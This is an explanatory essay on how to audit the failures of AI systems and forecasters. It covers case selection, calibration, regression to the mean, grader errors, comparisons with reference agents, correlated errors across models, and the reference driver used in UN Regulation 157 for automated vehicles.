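*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts the average sales of each item. Every item that sold nothing on a given day will seem over-forecast, because expected sales are always above zero. Items with very high sales will tend to seem under-forecast. Both patterns appear even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

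The same result can also suggest different forecasts in different settings. If a small luxury dealer sells ten cars in a day, that is probably its best day in a decade, and the forecast was probably lower. If a supermarket sells ten bottles of orange juice in a day, that is probably a bad day, and the forecast was probably higher. Tichy therefore recommends grouping items by their forecast and checking whether those expected to sell about five averaged five. An auditor of the parliamentary forecasts should likewise collect all the 90% forecasts and count how many came true. Averaging the forecasts for only the failed bills would make even a well-calibrated model appear to overestimate the chance that bills pass.

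An auditor who cares mainly about extremes can use a score designed for them. Suppose floods begin at 100 mm of rain. For every day, wet or dry, the auditor looks up the probability that the forecaster gave to more than 100 mm, more than 110 mm and so on, and adds up the Brier scores. Predicting a flood on a dry day then raises the score, which is worse. With a score of this kind, Lerch and colleagues' perfect forecaster got 0.018, the one who always gave the average got 0.019, and the extremist got 0.575. In their tests, though, such scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasters.

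### Missed records and false alarms

The choice of cases can also decide which of two systems looks better. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether AI weather models predict extreme weather as well as physics-based models do. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model the European weather centre uses, on the same forecasts for 2022. They counted an event as extreme if it broke the heat, cold or wind record for that place and month.

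HRES generally had the smallest errors in the cases where a record really fell. The table shows how the models did on heat records.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not happen | Records predicted per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed fewer heat records partly because it predicted so many, and about two thirds of its predicted records were false alarms. An audit of missed records would not include those false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that also counted them, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range.

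That score is also biased. It penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, and arguably favours AI models trained to minimise squared error. When the researchers corrected every model's forecasts for miscalibration, HRES no longer had a consistent lead. The models contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had the least. They differed mainly in how readily they predicted extremes. The best choice therefore depends on how much harm a missed heatwave does compared with a false alarm. The same goes for a medical AI. If auditors review only the diseases it missed, a system that sends every patient to hospital will look safest, because the audit leaves out unnecessary referrals.

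### Too many failures, or just enough

Counting the failures can reveal overconfidence that reading them can't. If 80 of the 1,000 events fail instead of the 50 implied by the model's forecasts, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the model was overconfident. The standard deviation of the number of failures is √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9, so 80 is more than four standard deviations above 50.

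The count doesn't show which 30 failures were the extra ones. If every event really had a 92% chance, all 80 failures are alike, each forecast was three points too high, and the avoidable part of the score is only 0.0009 per forecast. If instead 968 events had a 95% chance and 32 had no chance at all, then 32 forecasts were badly wrong, the other 48 or so failures were bad luck, and the avoidable part averages about 0.029, roughly 32 times as much. In both cases, a better forecaster would have given some or all of the events lower probabilities, but the same events would still have failed to happen.

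The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Suppose the 1,000 forecasts concern only 100 bills, with ten forecasts per bill that all succeed or fail together. The standard deviation then rises to about 22, and 80 failures are no longer surprising.

A normal number of failures doesn't show that the model's errors were unavoidable either, because a calibrated forecaster can still ignore useful information. Suppose that information separated the events into 800 that were certain and 200 that had a 75% chance. That still gives about 50 failures, all among the 200. A model that gives every event a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.0475, against 0.0375 for one that uses the information, so about a fifth of the first model's expected error was avoidable.

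An auditor has to look at the successes to discover this. Suppose the events are bills, and the 200 uncertain ones are those that caused a public dispute within the governing coalition. A reviewer who looked only at the 50 failures would find a dispute in every file and might conclude that the model should have expected each bill to fail. But the other 150 disputed bills passed. The evidence supported lowering the forecast to 75%, so each bill would still probably pass.

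### Why failures seem to fix themselves

Developers can test a fix by rerunning the cases that failed. Some will succeed the second time even without the fix, because they failed partly by chance. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose an agent has 900 easy tasks, which fail 5% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which fail half the time. On the first run, about 45 easy tasks and 50 hard ones fail. If the developer reruns those 95 tasks with the same agent, about 68 will succeed. A developer who had edited the instructions between the runs might report that the edit fixed 72% of the failures. But if the developer also reran the 905 tasks that had succeeded, about 68 of them would now fail, and the total number of failures would again be about 95.

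An AI agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) had nine models attempt 160 accounting tasks eight times each. Claude Fable 5 fully completed 20.1% of the tasks at least once, but only 1.9% every time. It succeeded on 9.5% of all runs, so it failed more than half of its attempts even on the tasks it completed at least once. To find out whether a new version is better, a developer should run the old and new versions equally often, on past successes as well as past failures.

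Forecasts can also regress toward the mean, because the model may give a different probability each time it is asked, even though the outcome of a resolved question stays the same. If its answers to one question range from 85% to 95% and the event doesn't happen, the runs that said 95% get the worst scores. Asking the question again will usually produce a lower probability and a better score, even though the model hasn't improved.

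Selection for low scores can also affect a benchmark. Benchek and colleagues chose their tasks from a pool of 599, keeping groups of tasks on which three earlier models had scored poorly. They acknowledge that this may lower the scores of those models and related ones. Fresh runs would remove the part of this effect that came from bad luck during the selection, but not the part that came from choosing tasks that are unusually hard for those three models.

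### An audit of 100 failed merger forecasts

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a working system that predicts whether announced takeovers will go through. Investors who buy the target's shares after the announcement gain if the deal closes and lose if it collapses. Twelve research agents collect information from sources such as merger agreements and shareholder lists, and a version of GPT-4o trained on past deals uses it to estimate the probabilities.

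The researchers tested the system on 1,115 forecasts about 404 deals from 2025, then had GPT-5 assign a main cause to each of the 100 largest squared errors.

| Main cause | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The prompt lacked an important fact, or had an old or wrong version | 60 |
| The model gave too little weight to a fact in the prompt | 20 |
| The model identified the right risks but gave the wrong probability | 17 |
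| An outside shock that nobody could plausibly have anticipated | 3 |
| The model invented a fact | 0 |

The list has no category for a reasonable forecast followed by an unlikely result, so we can't conclude that 97 of the 100 errors were avoidable. The "outside shock" category covers events such as a geopolitical crisis or a disease outbreak. If a deal had a 10% chance of losing an ordinary shareholder vote, and lost it, GPT-5 would have to attribute the error to the information or the model. Nakayashiki gave some models the option to say that nothing needed to change, but GPT-5 had no equivalent.

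Jajal and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5 had access to each deal's outcome, but it could probably have inferred it anyway. If a 98% forecast is among the worst errors, the deal must have failed.

The audit did not include forecasts that turned out well, so it can't show whether the prompts for those forecasts had fewer gaps. The researchers also don't say how many deals the 100 forecasts cover. There were about 2.8 forecasts per deal on average, so if the forecasts for a deal usually failed together, the 100 might come from only about 36 deals. GPT-5 could then have counted the same missing fact three times.

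Not all of the 100 forecasts were confident mistakes. In one published example, the model gave a 45% chance of a good result to a deal that was later completed.

The researchers say that the prompt in each of their examples lacked a single fact that "would have flipped the conclusion", but another part of their paper gives some reason to doubt this. In one example, the model gave a 65% chance of success to a deal that failed. The prompt omitted that ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, had recommended rejecting the deal. When the researchers added a negative ISS recommendation to the information about a different deal, the forecast fell only from 82% to 73%. Opposition from a major shareholder lowered it to 54%. Neither change made the model expect failure, though the same facts might matter more in another deal.

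The researchers could test all 60 cases by adding the missing fact to each and running the model again to see how much its output changes. To learn how much the output should change, they would also have to count how often deals with the same problem went through.

Whether the 60 errors were avoidable also depends on what information the forecasting model had. The missing facts were public, but the researchers had turned off web search so that the system couldn't look up how the deals ended. The model therefore couldn't use any facts that its prompt left out. A live system with web search might have found many of them, so the audit is a good reason to improve the search, even if it can't show how many errors that would have prevented.

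### What the merger study did better

For every deal in the test, whatever its result, GPT-5 also wrote a checklist of less obvious risks and reassuring facts that somebody could have discovered around the time of the announcement. The instructions excluded facts that became public later, unless documented signs of them existed at the announcement. The trained model's reports covered 50.2% of the checklist on average, compared with 21.5% for the original GPT-4o.

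Checklist coverage is a better basis for judging avoidable error than the list of causes, because it measures successes and failures in the same way. An auditor could compare the coverage for deals that collapsed with the coverage for deals that closed. If the model missed half the items in both groups, its omissions would not explain the failures. However, the checklists could include research published up to about a week after the announcement, by which time the first forecast may already have been made. The trained model's reports may also have covered more items partly because they were longer, with an average of 33 claims against 9 for the original model.

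The study also shows that hindsight can be useful in training. For each past deal, one model studied the whole history, including the outcome. A second model then wrote the report a forecaster should have written at an earlier date, using only facts available by then. It used the history only to decide which of those facts deserved attention. Training on these reports improved the system's main score on new deals from 0.183 to 0.151 (lower is better).

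An explanation written with hindsight may be wrong about a single deal, but the researchers used explanations from 1,244 deals, most of them successful, and tested the system on deals it had never seen. For the early stages of a deal, they also trained the model on a blend of the actual outcome and the probability implied by the share price, rather than treating the outcome as the probability the model should have given. Without the blend, the score worsened to 0.181.

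The main score should be read with some caution because it gives good and bad results equal total weight, although only about 14% of the deals ended badly. By the earlier formula, the best answer for a deal with an 86% chance of ending well is then 50%. The score therefore rewards pessimism, and part of the improvement may come from that. Hindsight training improved the score by 0.032, of which 0.023 came from calibration as this score measures it and 0.009 from discrimination, which a general shift towards pessimism would not improve. Jajal and colleagues chose the weighting partly because collapsed deals are costly to investors. But an investor can allow for that cost when deciding how many shares to buy, and still wants a probability that isn't skewed towards pessimism.

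### When the grader is wrong

Some of the worst-scoring outputs are not failures. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model to recommend repairs for car warranty claims. A second model graded its answers to 1,500 test cases against the recorded repairs and scored 81 of them below 0.8 out of 1. People inspected these 81 answers and found that 19 meant the same as the recorded repair. For example, the model had written "replace tire", while the record also explained how it got damaged.

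Another 16 named a larger or smaller part than the record did, such as the whole sunroof instead of its track and shade. Mo and colleagues treat these as real differences because they can affect the estimated cost. The remaining 46 left out a repair or named the wrong action or part. Between 23% and 43% of the apparent failures were harmless or debatable, depending on how one counts the 16.

The grader may also have passed many poor answers. In a separate set of 200 claims, people scored 18.5% of the trained model's answers below 0.8. At that rate, the 1,500 test cases would contain about 280 weak answers, but the grader found only 81. The people may have been stricter than the grader, or the 200 claims may have been harder than the test cases, but we can't tell by inspecting only the low-scoring answers.

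False failures make up a larger share of all reported failures as a system improves. Benchek and colleagues compared their grading model with the majority verdict of three experts on 1,687 yes-or-no criteria. The grader wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the answers met, and wrongly passed 28 of the 867 that they did not. Only 2.4% of its reported failures were false, because about half of the criteria were unmet. Suppose a better system meets 980 of 1,000 criteria and the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader will wrongly fail about 25 of the 980 and correctly fail about 19 of the other 20, so more than half of the reported failures will be false. Benchek and colleagues had experts confirm that the low-scoring runs contained real errors before they classified the causes.

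An output can score badly because the question is faulty. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested 12 models on maths problems in 11 languages. One problem asked what percentage of some puppies had spots. In the English text, each of Ibrahim's dogs had "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key still gave 89%, although the translated text supported 11%. Every model failed both versions of this problem in both languages. When every model fails the same item, it makes sense to check the item for errors before blaming the models.

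### Categories that depend on the procedure

Classifying real failures by cause is also difficult. Beesetty wanted to measure how often a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it, which he called "compositional collapse". He used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for evidence of this and other faults, and a program then gave each failed answer a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order.

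Half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one fault, so the results depended heavily on the order of the checks. Collapse accounted for 76.4% of failures under one order and 26.4% under another. Reversing two of the checks changed the most common fault in 11 of the 12 models. GPT-5 also had to choose one main cause for each merger forecast, although a forecast can both lack one fact and give too little weight to another. Different instructions might have changed the 60, 20 and 17 considerably.

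Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge a sample of the answers. Their agreement with Claude was 0.93 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.09 on whether it showed collapse, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on collapse, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. When Claude received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64. Claude's original instructions were to search every answer for evidence of each fault, which may have encouraged it to find some.

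The mistranslated puppy problems show how a wrong answer key can lead to a false diagnosis. With its original instructions, Claude found collapse in 27 of 32 Bengali and Chinese answers to these problems. One group of people found it in 4, and the other found it in 8.

Beesetty recommends reporting how often several categories apply to the same failure, changing the order of the checks, comparing the labels with labels from independent people, and looking closely at items where the disagreements all go one way. These steps take little time compared with a month spent on the wrong repair.

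### Better ways to choose cases

The worst outputs are a good place to look for possible faults, but an auditor also needs to sample ordinary outputs to find out how common a fault is and how often it leads to failure.

A random sample is the simplest choice and gives a fair picture of the system. But if the system fails 5% of the time, 200 random outputs will contain only about ten failures. The sample may be large enough to estimate how often the system searches carelessly, but ten failures are too few to learn much about why it fails.

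An auditor can also select cases by the system's output, for instance by reviewing a random half of its 95% forecasts. Ideally, the auditor draws this sample before the questions resolve, so that the results can't influence the choice. The auditor can also use other facts known at the time of the forecast. For example, an auditor worried about financial disasters can review every forecast about a bank in trouble, including those where the bank survived.

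If failures are rare, it makes sense to review a larger share of them and correct for this with weights. The weight of each case is one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts failed, and blind reviewers read all 50 failures and a random tenth of the successes. These figures are invented:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 50 | 950 |
| Forecasts reviewed | 50 | 95 |
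| Weight of each | 1 | 10 |
| Serious flaw found | 30 | 19 |
| Estimated total with a serious flaw | 30 | 190 |

Without the weights, 34% of the reviewed forecasts are seriously flawed, and 61% of the flawed ones failed. With the weights, about 22% of all forecasts are flawed, and about 14% of those fail, compared with under 3% of the rest. The flaw is well worth fixing, but most forecasts that have it still come true. The 22% estimate has a margin of error of about seven points because it relies on only 95 successes.

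These weights restore the original proportions of failures and successes, unlike the merger study's main score, which gives failures far more weight than their share of the cases. The weights only work if every kind of case had some chance of being selected, so they can't correct an audit that reviews no successes.

When several forecasts concern the same deal or bill, the auditor should select whole deals or bills rather than individual forecasts, and count each deal or bill as one piece of evidence when calculating the margin of error. Someone should also check the grading of some outputs that passed, because a failure wrongly graded as a pass will otherwise count as a success in every later calculation.

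## Would a comparable agent with the same information have avoided the error?

A well-chosen sample shows how often a fault leads to failure, but the auditor still has to work out how well anyone could have done with the information available. One way is to give the same task to a *reference agent*, which is a person, model or rule used as the standard for comparison. If another model had read the same news in early March and given the parliamentary bill a 60% chance of passing, the first model's 90% might look careless. Whether it was careless depends on what the other model knew and how the auditor chose it.

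### Conditions for a fair reference

A fair reference agent has the same information as the audited system and the same opportunity to search for more. It answers at the same moment, or in conditions that reproduce that moment, and spends a similar amount of time and money. The auditor chooses it before learning the outcome and scores it on every case, because scoring it only on failures would favour an agent that always predicts disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

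When the reference is a person, smaller differences matter too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks developers to state how much time people had and how the test they took differed from the model's.

Whether a comparable agent would have done better can depend on how much time the auditor allows it. *PaperBench* (2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1, now an old model, at replicating published AI research. The model led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. An auditor would therefore have concluded that a person given 36 hours would have done better than the model, but a person given ten hours would not.

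### Why the information has to match

An auditor usually has a fuller file than the system had, and giving that file to the reference agent can make the comparison unfair. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much difference this makes in medicine by testing GPT-5.5 on 181 cases it could solve from the complete file. In one condition, the model started with the opening facts and requested further evidence one item at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33.1% of cases. In the other, it read the whole case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts, and a fresh session made a diagnosis from those. With three facts chosen this way, it was right in 73.5% of cases.

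Some requests repeated earlier ones or found nothing, so three requests produced only about two new facts on average. But when Ling cut the number of chosen facts to match, accuracy was still 63.0%. The main difficulty was knowing what to ask for. In 65% of cases, six requests failed to uncover the fact the model ranked most useful once it had seen everything. Offering a menu of possible requests, without their results, did not help.

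If a reference model reads the final file and names the right disease, the auditor learns only that the file contained the answer. The decisive scan may be in the file only because the first diagnosis failed and a doctor then ordered more tests. In a fair comparison, the reference model would start with the patient's first complaint and choose its own tests. The scan may still belong to the information set, because the system could have ordered it, but the auditor needs evidence that a comparable agent would have ordered it.

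Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports a similar contrast. Researchers at the US hospital group gave 21 models the details of 29 cases in stages. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Earlier in the cases, the models failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Not all of this contrast comes from the missing information, because listing possible diagnoses is a different task from naming the final one. Ling's comparison avoids this problem because the task stayed the same.

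### Estimating the avoidable part

A reference agent can help to estimate the avoidable part of the expected score even though nobody knows q. Let p be the system's probability and r the reference's. The irreducible part, q(1 − q), is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one expected Brier score from the other:

(p − q)² − (r − q)².

This difference equals the avoidable part if the reference gave exactly q, and is smaller than the avoidable part if the reference was somewhat wrong. The average difference over many cases therefore estimates the minimum that was avoidable. If the reference does no better than the system, we can't tell whether the error was avoidable, because both may have used the information badly.

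A single case can't give this estimate. Suppose the system assigns a bill a 90% chance of passing and the reference assigns it 60%. If the bill fails, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36, so the reference does better by 0.45. If it passes, the errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so the reference does worse by 0.15. These numbers are the same whether the evidence supported 60% or 90%.

Over many such bills, the reference would win by an average of 0.09 if q = 0.6 and lose by the same amount if q = 0.9. With q = 0.6, an auditor needs about 43 independent questions before the gap is twice its standard error. If the system gives 90% and the evidence supports 85%, the auditor needs about 800. Both agents should answer the same questions, because luck then affects both scores together. If they answered different questions, the auditor would need about 80 for each agent instead of 43, and one set might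 be harder.

For tasks with a right or wrong answer, the informative cases are those where only one agent succeeded. Ling's figures imply that after three steps, the model was right with facts from the complete file but wrong with its own requests in 78 cases, and the reverse in 5. By McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing paired results, the probability of a split this uneven would be far below one in a million if both conditions were equally good.

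*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a comparison that meets most of the conditions for fairness. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots the same 99 questions. It picked the bots based on their results on other questions and didn't show them the professionals' forecasts. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the average scores were too close to separate. A reviewer who looked at only one question would probably have found that the professionals did better, even though the full set showed no clear difference.

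### Running the same model again

The easiest comparison is with more runs of the audited model. If most of them succeed, the original failure was probably random, but if they keep failing, the fault is more stable.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications, such as which deposits count as large. Each question came with two sets of documents that called for the same kind of answer, so the researchers could check whether an error on one set made an error on the other more likely.

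| Model | Overall error rate | Second answer wrong if first was wrong | Second answer wrong if first was right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

A ratio of 1 would mean the two errors were independent. Toles and colleagues conclude from the high ratios that most errors came from false beliefs rather than chance. The ratio alone is weak evidence for this, because differences in question difficulty can also raise it. In the earlier example, an agent fails 5% of the time on 900 tasks and half the time on another 100. All its failures are due to chance, yet its ratio is 3.8.

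The share of errors that recur is more informative. It is 29% for that imaginary agent and 76% for Gemini, which suggests that Gemini's errors were mostly stable. Mistral has the lowest ratio in the table but the highest share of recurring errors. The documents changed between runs, so a mistake caused by one oddly worded transaction might not recur even if the model always made it on that document.

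A fault that recurs in every run may still be unavoidable, as when the model lacks a necessary document. A model that gives the bill 90% in every run may also be consistently right. But if its forecasts vary between runs, some of the error is avoidable whatever q is, provided that extra runs were practical. The average of (p − q)² over many runs equals the squared distance between the average forecast and q, plus the variance of the forecasts. If half the runs say 90% and half say 60%, the variance is 0.0225, and averaging enough runs would remove nearly all of it. The auditor can calculate this variance without knowing the outcome.

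### Base rates, people and prices

A *base rate* is the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. In the earlier example, three quarters of the bills that caused a public dispute within the coalition still passed, so a simple rule would give every such bill a 75% chance of passing. If the model does worse than this rule over many disputed bills, it is making avoidable errors, because anyone could have counted the past cases. But after a failure, a reviewer can keep narrowing the category, perhaps to disputed tax bills in election years, until most of the bills in it failed. To prevent this, the auditor should write down the category before seeing the outcomes.

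Even a simple comparison of a model's average forecast with the share of questions that resolved "yes" can reveal a general bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 resolved Metaculus questions. On average, they overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points.

The people used for comparison should be able to do the job themselves. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its aim of comparing AI with people in general. But a bank auditing a mortgage error should ask mortgage underwriters. It should ask several, since they may disagree as widely as the radiologists who reviewed blind.

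A crowd forecast or market price is useful because it is a dated judgment made before anyone knew the outcome. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, used prices from the prediction market Polymarket to study errors on questions whose outcomes were still unknown. They asked four models to recall the results of 1,300 past markets and to forecast others. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past markets and checked how well the model remembered them.

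Models that remembered similar markets better gave forecasts closer to the market price. False memories were linked to larger errors than missing ones. Compared with a partly correct memory, each wrongly remembered result among the ten was associated with an increase in squared error of about 0.02, and each result the model could not recall with an increase of about 0.007. An auditor can look for false memories before a question resolves, so the outcome can't bias the finding. However, Bhaskara and colleagues note that recall and forecasting may both be poor for another reason, such as too little training data on a topic.

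A gap between a forecast and the price doesn't directly measure avoidable error, because the models had to rely on memory while traders could read the news. Spiro's comparison has the same problem. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, but the crowd could follow events and the models had only each question and its background description. Letting a model see the price creates a different problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model may match human forecasters simply by copying them. In an audit, a visible price is part of the information the model had, and ignoring it without a good reason may itself be the avoidable error.

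### When some model got it right

Developers can now run a failed task on dozens of models, and one of them will often succeed. Suppose ten independent agents each have a 20% chance of being right. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. But any one of them, chosen beforehand, would still have had an 80% chance of failing.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that almost every error was avoidable, because if 15 agents guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%.

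It is also hard to know in advance which model will be right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested four ways of choosing among 15 models for each question. Picking a correct model whenever there was one would have raised accuracy 4.4 percentage points above that of the best single model. The most successful method achieved about a tenth of that gain, which was within the range of chance, and two methods made the results worse. In another, GPT-5 mini received a description of each model's strengths and chose the same model every time.

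The trap is harder to see with probabilities. Suppose ten forecasters read the same news, and their estimates for the bill scatter around 85% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of the ten will be about 70% on average. A reviewer who picks out the most doubtful forecaster after the bill fails may mistake that low estimate for better judgment.

The auditor should name one reference agent in advance or report what share of a fixed group succeeded. If nine of ten comparable models usually avoid an error that the audited model makes in most of its runs, the case that the error was avoidable is strong. If only two of ten avoid it, the case is weak, and the auditor should run those two again, because a model can complete a task once and fail most of its other attempts, as the accounting tests by Benchek and colleagues showed.

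A reference can also be lucky over a whole series of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who faces many questions about US politics that all depend on an election with even odds. The forecaster can guess the winner and base every answer on that guess. This gives excellent results half the time, and is more likely to top a leaderboard than giving answers that reflect the uncertainty. If several forecasters gamble like this, the one at the top is probably a gambler who guessed right, and would make a poor reference.

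Choosing the reference by its results on separate questions helps only if those questions don't depend on the same event. The auditor should also require enough questions, since a high average over a few may be luck. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, one bot's average score was high enough for the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score partly for this reason.

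### When every reference fails

A mistake that every comparable model makes may still have been avoidable, because the models may share a blind spot. In Manrique and colleagues' test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. The strongest reference model may therefore be the most likely to share a strong system's mistakes.

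Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are both wrong. If their error rates are a and b and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose the audited model and the reference model are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong 10.4% of the time. The reference model is then wrong in 52% of the cases the audited model gets wrong, instead of 20%, so it reveals fewer than half of the audited model's errors.

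Choosing a model from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second method of reading the models, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly more often than pairs from the same family. A less similar model may also be less accurate, which cancels the benefit.

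Some differences between models matter. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best combination's score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, because those two models' forecasts were so similar. Excluding Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone.

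Correlated forecast errors can also give a false impression of a shared blind spot. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models and calls the models "a single oracle with noise". But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose all events have a 70% chance and two good forecasters typically miss that figure by 10 percentage points, in unrelated directions. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.95, because most of each error comes from the randomness of the outcome they share. Checking whether the models depart from a well-informed crowd in the same direction would be a better test for a shared blind spot.

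Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all models share. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for free answers, every model failed the same 10. Correct guesses among the four options had made it look as if at least one model always knew the answer.

An auditor must therefore find out why all the references failed. Manrique and colleagues examined the five questions that all 15 models missed. For two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. One depended on an official resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The models could have avoided the errors on "both" and "none" with the information they had. But because they lacked the text of the resolution, an auditor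 can infer little about how well they reasoned from their failure on that question.

### A standard that moves

The best available agent for comparison changes over time. Metaculus has compared its professional forecasters with a team of leading bots in several tournaments, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

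| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate test against people with excellent forecasting records. In mid-2025, there was good evidence that a team of professionals would have avoided some of the error in the best bots' forecasts, but by summer 2026 the same comparison no longer supported that claim.

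An auditor should judge a forecast from spring 2025 against the people and models available then. A developer deciding whether to upgrade may also want to know if a 2026 model would avoid the same mistake, but the answer doesn't show that the old system used its information badly.

The auditor also has to decide how good the reference agent should be. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the ten best bots. A forecast could be better than the typical bot's and still contain error that the best bots would have avoided. Courts face a similar choice when they ask what a reasonable person would have done, as do engineers who define a reference driver for judging crashes of automated vehicles. It makes sense for an AI audit to report comparisons with both a typical agent and the best one available at similar cost. A developer looking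 for improvements needs the higher standard, but falling short of it may not be enough to call the system careless.

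## How are reference drivers used to judge crashes of automated vehicles?

Regulators have written a reference driver into their rules for automated vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that control steering and speed within a lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads where pedestrians are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a "competent and careful human driver", with a set reaction time, in the same situation.

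The annex covers three kinds of danger: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes hard. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated system should avoid it too. The annex sets the driver's reaction time and braking before any vehicle is tested, so nobody can make them stricter after seeing a crash. A collision counts as unpreventable if the simulated driver could not have avoided it, although under the annex automated systems should avoid some of those too.

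### A car cuts in

The annex offers two versions of the driver as guidance. One, the reactive driver, notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower than the automated car. The gap closes by 11.5 m in the 1.15 seconds before the reference driver brakes. If full braking were immediate, the gap would close by another 10² / (2 × 7.6) = 6.6 m before the speeds matched, so the driver would need about 18 m. Because braking builds up gradually, the driver needs about 21 m, and a collision after a closer cut-in counts as unpreventable.

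The regulation also sets a minimum requirement for every system. At this closing speed, the system must avoid a collision if the other car is more than about 11.8 m ahead. This distance is measured later than the reactive driver's 18 m, when the other car's front tyre is already 30 cm over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 7.2 m. The gap was therefore about 19 m when the movement became visible, close to what the reactive driver needs. The critical gap for the same cut-in can be 12 m or 19 m, depending on when it is measured.

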